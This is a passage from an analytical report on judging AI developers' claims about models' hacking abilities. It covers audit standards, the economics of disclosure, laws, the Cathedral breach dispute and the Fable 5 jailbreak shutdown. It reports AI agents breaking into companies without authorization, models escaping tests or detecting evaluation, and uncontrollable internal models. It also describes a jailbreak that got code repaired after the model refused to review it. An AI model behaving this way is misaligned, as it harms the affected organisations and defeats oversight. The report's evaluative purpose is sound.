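Laws could require independent verification, so that it no longer depends on developers' goodwill. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The audits will check compliance, so they won't necessarily test claims about hacking ability.

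Three federal proposals were pending in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would compel access most directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
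- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In practice, a developer would probably have to open the model to testing to get that approval.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models, as the other two would, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Government evaluators with a legal right of access wouldn't need to please the developer. But they might be unable to publish their findings, especially about flaws that intelligence agencies want to keep secret. The right of access helps customers only if it comes with a duty to report at least the main conclusions.

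### The minimum for a hacking claim

A full audit isn't necessary for every claim that a model can hack. A developer could make most of its claims checkable by meeting seven conditions:

- It names a fixed model version, states which safeguards were on, and keeps that version available to testers. Otherwise, two honest evaluators may measure different systems.
- It states the budget for each attempt in tokens, money and time, along with any human help. A capable model can fail simply because it runs out of tokens.
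- It gives a baseline by running an older model, and preferably a cheap rival, with the same tools and budget on the same targets. Mozilla's 271 bugs can't show how much Mythos Preview added, because Mozilla improved its tools at the same time.
- It sets the sampling rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, as with Anthropic's reviewed findings, the sample may not represent the rest.
- It reports all attempts, including failures, abandoned targets and runs in which the model broke the rules. Without them, nobody can calculate a success rate or a cost per success.
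- Outsiders choose some of the targets and keep them secret until the test. This makes it harder for the developer to pick easy ones, and flaws that nobody has published can't be in the model's training data.
- The evaluators may publish their conclusions, including unfavourable ones, without the developer's approval. The developer can correct factual errors and ask for a delay while maintainers fix a flaw, but the agreement sets a date after which the evaluators are free to publish.

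## What do AI companies gain by publishing, and by staying silent?

A developer that met all seven conditions would sometimes have to publish results that hurt it. The law does not require most of these conditions, so what outsiders learn depends largely on what the developer expects to gain or lose by publishing. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with the example of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyers do.

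### The economics of disclosure

Suppose a model's hacking ability is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 80 on some scale, and only the developer knows which. Customers can check any figure the developer publishes, and they value the developer at the level of ability they expect the model to have.

If nobody publishes, customers expect each developer to be at the average, 50, so a developer at 80 gains by publishing. Once customers realise this, they expect a silent developer to be at 20 or 50, which averages 35. A developer at 50 then also gains by publishing. Only the weakest developer has no reason to publish, so customers can infer that a silent developer is at 20.

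Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. If it held for AI developers, a security leader could treat every missing number as a bad one. But *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the argument assumes disclosure costs nothing and antifraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

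In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing, such as the harm done when competitors learn from what a company publishes. Lecture slides by Zhu, *Verrecchia (1983)*, show that managers then publish only news above a threshold. If publishing costs 20 in the example, a developer at 80 is left with 60, which is still more than 50. A developer at 50 would be left with 30, less than the 35 it gets by saying nothing, so it stays silent and customers can no longer tell it apart from a developer at 20.

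Customers' expectations can change that outcome. If they assume from the start that a silent developer is at 20, the developer at 50 gains by publishing, because the 30 it keeps after the cost is more than 20. Both outcomes are possible for any cost between 15 and 30. Customers can therefore make publishing worth the cost if enough of them ask for the same missing figure and mark a developer down for withholding it.

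When customers can't check the figures, every developer claims 80, so customers learn nothing and value them all at 50. Game theorists call such uninformative claims babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk conveys nothing when the two sides have directly opposed interests, whereas parties who want the same thing can tell each other everything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between, in which the better-informed side reveals only the range that contains the truth. By that logic, customers might believe a developer that calls a model's ability "high", but not one that gives an exact score nobody can test.

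*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places checkable claims at one end of a continuum and claims that carry no penalty if false at the other. Red-team reports contain both kinds. Anyone can examine the fix for the wolfSSL flaw, but Anthropic withheld the write-ups behind its April claim to have found thousands more serious flaws. That claim was close to the no-penalty end, though the company would lose customers' trust if the write-ups turned out to be empty.

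The example also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good. A score of 80 may please an investor and alarm a regulator. A developer that doesn't know which reaction will be stronger can avoid the worst outcome by saying nothing, which is the idea behind *Silence is Safest* (2018). The paper cites research showing that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings. A developer may therefore also withhold a score because it is already well regarded.

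### Reasons to stress capability

Anthropic had a financial interest in looking capable. It submitted a confidential draft of its share offering on 1 June, eight weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and its shares began trading on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion and that the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price.

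Anthropic was worth around $380 billion in April (Nolan, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, 2026) and about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, based on shares outstanding (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Mythos can't explain the whole rise, because sales also grew quickly. Annual revenue was running at $30 billion in April (Nolan, 2026), and third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion works out to about $68 billion a year.

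These figures establish a benefit but not a motive. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* notes that both companies published warnings about AI and filed to go public within the same fortnight. The timing is weak evidence of a plan, because both companies warn about AI so often that some warnings were bound to coincide with the filings.

The evidence for a sales motive is similar, though a company with that motive can also want to protect the world's software. Anthropic sells Claude Security and planned to charge a high price for Mythos Preview. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Glasswing was good brand-building and "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". He was describing the programme's likely effect, not Anthropic's motive, and he also called it a responsible safety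 initiative.

Both companies also openly try to influence policy, and critics suspect that they exaggerate to do it. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic's support for regulation is documented, but the claim that it inflates its findings to promote regulation is an inference. Outside tests of Mythos Preview count against that claim, at least for exploit development.

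The effect of rivals' announcements is easier to document. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and that Anthropic disclosed similar breaches at three companies just over a week later. Meta has also reported that models escaped from its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

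That sequence looks like unravelling, because each disclosure made silence from the other developers more suspicious. However, Grossman and Milgrom assumed that the seller already knows the bad news. UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found its three cases only after searching 141,006 test transcripts. A developer that never searches has nothing to disclose, so it makes sense to ask a silent developer whether it has searched.

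Anthropic's explanation is that defenders needed a head start before similar models became widely available. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, as writing that warnings about AI are "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives express more fear in private than in the press. Coxon was writing about the danger of AI in general, not exploit scores. His statement is good evidence that people at Anthropic believe the warnings, but they can still overestimate what a test result means.

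### Reasons to understate or withhold

A high score can delay a product under the developer's own safety framework. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra after finding it might have critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. A developer in that position would save time and money by finding that its model was just below the threshold.

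All twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. They often used vague words such as "severe" without a measurable test. Several judged risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, reports that Anthropic replaced binding safety commitments with aspirational goals early in the year. If a high score no longer forces a pause, the company has less reason to understate its results. But customers also learn less from a statement that a model remains within its safety framework.

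Customers also put commercial pressure on AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, after complaints about refusals, Anthropic said some users of its updated models would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This helps legitimate security teams, but the effect on everyone else depends on how many of the removed interventions would have stopped an attacker, and readers can't tell that from the percentage.

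Legal advice can also make a company's safety promises vaguer. ZURB, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports a lawyer's warning that breaking an overly specific safety promise can expose a company to a deceptive-marketing claim. It also reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published plans for containing an escaped model, and that OpenAI got the highest grade, 3 out of 5. The grades cover only published plans, so some companies may have better private ones. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June may also have discouraged candour, since Fortune (2026) described government intervention as a risk to Anthropic's listing.

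AI companies have sound security reasons for some secrecy. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory study of AI releases, considers what happens when searching for flaws with AI takes almost no effort. Attackers will then find a flaw whether or not anyone discloses it, and the defender's only remaining head start is the period when it has the newest model and the attacker is a generation behind. That supports a restricted release like Glasswing and justifies withholding details of unpatched flaws.

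Some silence is harder to justify. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for flaws in their own AI agents but issued no CVEs or advisories. Because security scanners look for CVE numbers, customers who had pinned their systems to a vulnerable version might never learn of the danger. Anthropic did update a page of security advice in its documentation. Still, a company that publishes thousands of findings about other people's software should expect questions when it doesn't catalogue flaws in its own.

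A shortage of computing power may also have limited the release of Mythos Preview. Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a security startup, told Nolan that Anthropic probably lacked the capacity to offer the model widely, though he shared its concern about misuse. This is an inference from the model's apparent size and price. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos, which fits either explanation, because the company could have spent that time building safeguards or finding more chips.

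### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
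|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the government gets | Reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | The full framework and model reports |
| What the public version may omit | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
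| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator |

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A security leader can use that description to ask the developer about what it removed.

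The ban on false statements is narrow. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer that exaggerated its success rate on a browser test might not break this rule. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework.

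The fine is also small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine is more serious and depends on the previous year's turnover. For Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, it would be about $138 million in 2026 and much higher in 2027. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines on these developers only since August 2026.

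New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Securities law may be a stronger check on false statements by a listed company. In the United States, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement or omission in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. This encourages accuracy, but it also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because it is harder to sue over a risk that was disclosed. Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which also quotes an expert on share offerings saying that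 long lists of risks are common.

Some critics read those pages as an attempt to frighten the public to promote the company's product. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, argues instead that the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. A security leader can test these readings by comparing what a developer tells investors, customers and regulators about the same model. The tone will normally vary, but any difference in the facts needs an explanation.

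### Unreleased models

None of these laws requires a developer to publish a full account of a model it uses only internally. SB 53 requires a public report when a company makes a new model available to others. For internal models, it requires the company to explain in its framework how it manages their risks and to give the state government non-public summaries of those risks.

In August, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed some details of one such model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. It also admitted it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no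 longer registered improvements in its models.

The gap had apparently widened by November. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* cites an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that these models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and that researchers haven't found reliable ways to control them in tests.

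Some evidence for the gap doesn't depend on anonymous sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof shows exceptional mathematical ability, but a security leader can't tell from it how well the model would attack a network.

The claim about employees' opinions is harder to weigh. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 staff, according to thezvi, so two dozen people at two companies are a tiny sample, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But many of them presumably own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price for the first time in premarket trading that day, but nobody has shown that the story caused the fall.

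OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back even when doing so is costly. Neither reply contradicts the report. Companies may also want to avoid telling rivals how far ahead they are or inviting regulation, but those motives are inferences.

A system card describes the models customers can buy, which may be well behind the ones a company has internally. This gap matters little for attacks by ordinary criminals, who can't use the internal models either. It matters more for forecasting, because internal models give some indication of what may be on sale in a few months, and it matters a great deal if someone steals one.

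### Partners and critics have interests too

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Upstarts Media names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies in Glasswing. A 1% rise in Anthropic's value gives Amazon and Google each a gain of more than $1 billion on paper. Their praise for its models therefore needs supporting figures, and AWS's launch-day post gave none.

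According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud providers also compete with it through their own models. Google, for example, gains when Anthropic's shares rise but loses when a customer picks Claude over Gemini.

Silence from partners is no more informative than praise, at least for the first weeks of the programme. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the partners' agreements included confidentiality terms, which Anthropic later loosened. An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners had asked for these terms. That is plausible, since few companies want to publicise their flaws, but a partner with a disappointing result may also have felt unable to publish it.

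Many of the sceptics, including AISLE and VulnCheck, sell security products or data. Upstarts Media reports that LayerX, a security startup, published a report on the dangers of Claude Code while the Mythos announcement was in the news. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's AI espionage disclosure* repeats critics' complaint that AI developers have a lot to gain when companies spend more on defence. The security firms and consultancies that comment on the developers also have a lot to gain from that spending.

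A critic's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its claims rather than reject them. AISLE's experiments used models that anyone can run, which let a reader discover the false alarms on repaired code. A critic's test with published prompts and public models is fairly easy to check, unlike a partner's testimonial, regardless of who paid for the test.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

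In October 2026 Anthropic was the subject of a red-team report. Cathedral, a startup a few months old, had attacked its systems under a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and that its AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours, through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

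The two sides agree on most of the facts. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and internal Slack messages. They also reached contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said they didn't reach source code or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

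According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post article, Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the break-in's consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

Each side had reasons to see it that way. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares and wanted customers to trust it with their data. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells AI-driven attack and defence to the US government and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Its founders came from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. An anonymous senior official in that administration told reporters that if such a young company could break in, China probably could too. The official wasn't neutral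 either, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of Claude.

The most useful outside opinion came from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who had studied Cathedral's findings. He called them serious and said they revealed a gap in how Anthropic manages its software suppliers, though he noted that the whole industry struggles with this. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security gave Anthropic credit for its response but said someone independent should verify that the attack routes are closed. This is good advice, although Ridge has a commercial interest in it because it sells security testing.

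Anthropic's complaint resembles software maintainers' complaint about Claude's severity ratings. People who find a flaw tend to rate it by what an attacker might do next, while the system's owners tend to rate it by what actually happened. A third party could settle much of the argument with a complete log of what the agents opened and copied, and an assessment of how useful the Slack messages about Anthropic's leading models would have been to a spy. Neither side has published such a log or assessment. Until someone does, security leaders can rely on the agreed facts, which already justify checking how much access their own company's suppliers have.

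The 12-hour figure deserves the same scrutiny as any vendor's. It leaves out the days of human effort, which may have taught the team where not to look. It also describes one success by one company's agents, without counting any other targets they may have tried.

### Which claims deserve belief

A statement is more credible when it hurts the person making it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors its models may detect when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. That warning undermines Anthropic's own system cards, but it also protects the company against lawsuits. The disclosure of the three break-ins is better evidence of candour because it was specific and embarrassing, and two of the three organisations didn't know about the activity until Anthropic told them.

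A developer's claim that its model is bad at something deserves extra credit, but a claim that the model is dangerously good at hacking does not, because that claim also advertises the product. Critics' claims can be judged the same way. Fort's admission that Mythos Preview was distinctly better at developing exploits carries weight because Fort's company, AISLE, competes with it.

Costly commitments are another sign that a developer is honest, provided that a bluffing developer couldn't afford to make them. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip doubts that Anthropic would give up the return on a model that may have cost over $1 billion to train just to feed the hype. But the training money is spent whether or not Anthropic releases it, so withholding the model costs only future sales. A bluffing developer with a disappointing model would lose fewer of those than an honest one. Anthropic's decision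 to let partners and the UK's AI Security Institute use the model is more convincing, because they would soon have noticed if it were weak.

Withholding is better evidence of caution than of capability. OpenAI delayed Astra while preparing for its listing, when a delay could have worried investors. Anthropic told Axios that it had postponed training a recent model to strengthen security, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay was or what it cost. One company's restraint also isn't always enough to protect anyone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) recounts that within hours of the Pentagon cutting its use of Claude in a dispute over safety limits, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to an AI researcher, companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors.

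It also helps if events can prove a claim wrong by a set date. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI could be capable within six to 12 months of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The period ends in September 2027, but the word "could" makes the warning hard to refute even if no swarm has appeared by then. A testable version would specify a simulated network, a budget and a success rate.

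The AI Security Institute made a prediction about its Zero Energy range that was specific enough to test, and itself announced that two models had proved it wrong.

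## How have governments, regulators and industry bodies acted on these reports?

In June 2026 the US government acted on a red-team finding in about a day. Researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Amazon's chief executive told the government on a Thursday, and by Friday night Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer worldwide. Other authorities moved more slowly and demanded less. British financial regulators, for instance, responded to Mythos Preview with a statement that created no new rules.

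### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

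Within days, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's refusals. The fullest public description of their report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the vulnerability-management company Luta Security, who reviewed it at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws first. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

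Much of what is known about the next two days comes from unnamed sources. For *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) spoke to two people familiar with Amazon, who said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's rivals.

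On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the administration called at 1 p.m. Washington time, set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The order is well documented because Bloomberg saw a copy. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also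 covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

### Conflicting accounts

David Sacks, the White House adviser, gave the administration's account on the record the next day. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (reproduced in part in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks said he believed this to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand.

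A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two versions may be closer than they sound. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that, on the calls, Amodei argued the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model offline could easily have taken that as a refusal.

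The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model, whereas Anthropic's side says the 90-minute deadline came without warning. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. That is a fair criticism, but Anthropic did have a copy of what it believed to be the underlying report and had apparently already shown it to Moussouris.

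Other claims have weaker support. Axios' sources said at least five more companies had called officials about Fable, and Fox Business reported that five had found a workaround themselves, but neither outlet named the companies. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic says officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak.

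Distrust had been building before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same account, the National Security Agency pushed for emergency export controls before Fable was released. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

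If the Post's account is right, the order makes more sense as a response to who had Mythos than to the jailbreak. The jailbreak bypassed safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. It also restricted access by nationality, which on paper would have blocked a British hospital's security team but not an American criminal. A simpler explanation, though, is that export law was the quickest tool available and officials accepted the restrictions that came with it.

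### Amazon as investor, host and tester

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by then but also competed with it, so a shutdown could either hurt or help Amazon. Amazon also sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud service and might have been blamed if a customer had used the model in an attack. Because these interests conflict, readers can infer little from them about why Jassy spoke up and nothing about whether the finding was serious.

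It isn't clear why Amazon tested Fable. Politico's source said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, while Kahn (*'Fix this code'*, 2026) says the date of first contact is unclear.

The order of those contacts matters because jailbreaks had no equivalent of coordinated disclosure. Amazon had no accepted rule for how long to give Anthropic before involving the government, and officials had no agreed scale for judging what Jassy told them.

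### How dangerous was the bypass?

Moussouris thought the order was misguided. She argued that finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is everyday defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse for defenders. Her opinion deserves weight because she helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, and she had spent years negotiating export-control exemptions for defensive security work, so she was unlikely to welcome new controls. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

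Kahn cites an Axios article in which an unnamed official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". That isn't a reason to doubt her description of the test, which others could check if Amazon or the government published the report.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its 12 June statement. All eight models Anthropic listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

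This was the right comparison, because an attacker gains little from tricking Fable into doing something that a freely available model will do anyway. But if the flaws in Amazon's test were easy, weaker models would find them too, and the test wouldn't show what the same bypass could get out of Fable on harder code. A better test would use the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and check whether the safeguards still held. Neither Anthropic's posts about the shutdown nor the published parts of Lutnick's letters describe such a test.

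The administration had more confidence in the evidence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's report that officials felt they had "proof" and were not persuaded by Amodei's arguments. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Moussouris's account of Amazon's report contradicts that, though one of the other companies could have found something worse.

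About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, then at the security startup Corridor, organised it. The signatories knew how defenders use these tools, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter isn't evidence of what the report contains. The signatories also overstated their case when they claimed that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. A month earlier, Mythos Preview had scored far higher than every other model on ExploitBench.

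Some supporters of export controls on AI also disliked the order. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California points out that the order barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from their research.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A chief information security officer could ask a vendor nearly the same questions.

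### How access returned

Access came back in two steps, starting on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so defenders in allied countries had to keep waiting.

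On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick cited a review of "diversion risks", meaning that the technology could reach people who shouldn't have it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to alert the government to malicious activity, to search for security risks and address them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

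The public evidence for the decision comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop an untested variation. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led to his order.

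Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic also promised to let government officials test major new models and their safeguards before release, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to show them its threat-intelligence reports before publication. These promises go further than the reassurances about a single bypass, and they could help officials judge the next bypass. But customers won't benefit directly unless the government publishes what it finds.

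Anthropic and its Glasswing partners also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic describes five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
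- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If a jailbreak adds no capability, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's retests, Amazon's bypass would probably get that score. The scale would have given officials a better question to debate than whether the jailbreak was "serious". But the company that drafted the scale also sells the model, and a tester who tries only easy flaws will find no capability gain however bad the jailbreak is, so the scale needs a rule for how hard the test has to be.

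### The industry briefing and the UK regulators

The first large industry response to Mythos Preview came much faster than the governments' responses. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and OWASP (a non-profit for software security) published a joint briefing. Its main authors were Robert Lee of SANS, Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic and Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* lists other contributors, including former CISA head Jen Easterly, Google security chief Heather Adkins and Moussouris. Another seventy security executives and technology chiefs edited or reviewed the briefing.

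The briefing warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term, because attackers can adopt new tools without the caution and bureaucracy that slow large companies. It called for organisations to adopt AI for defence faster and to revise their incident plans and policies for more automated defence.

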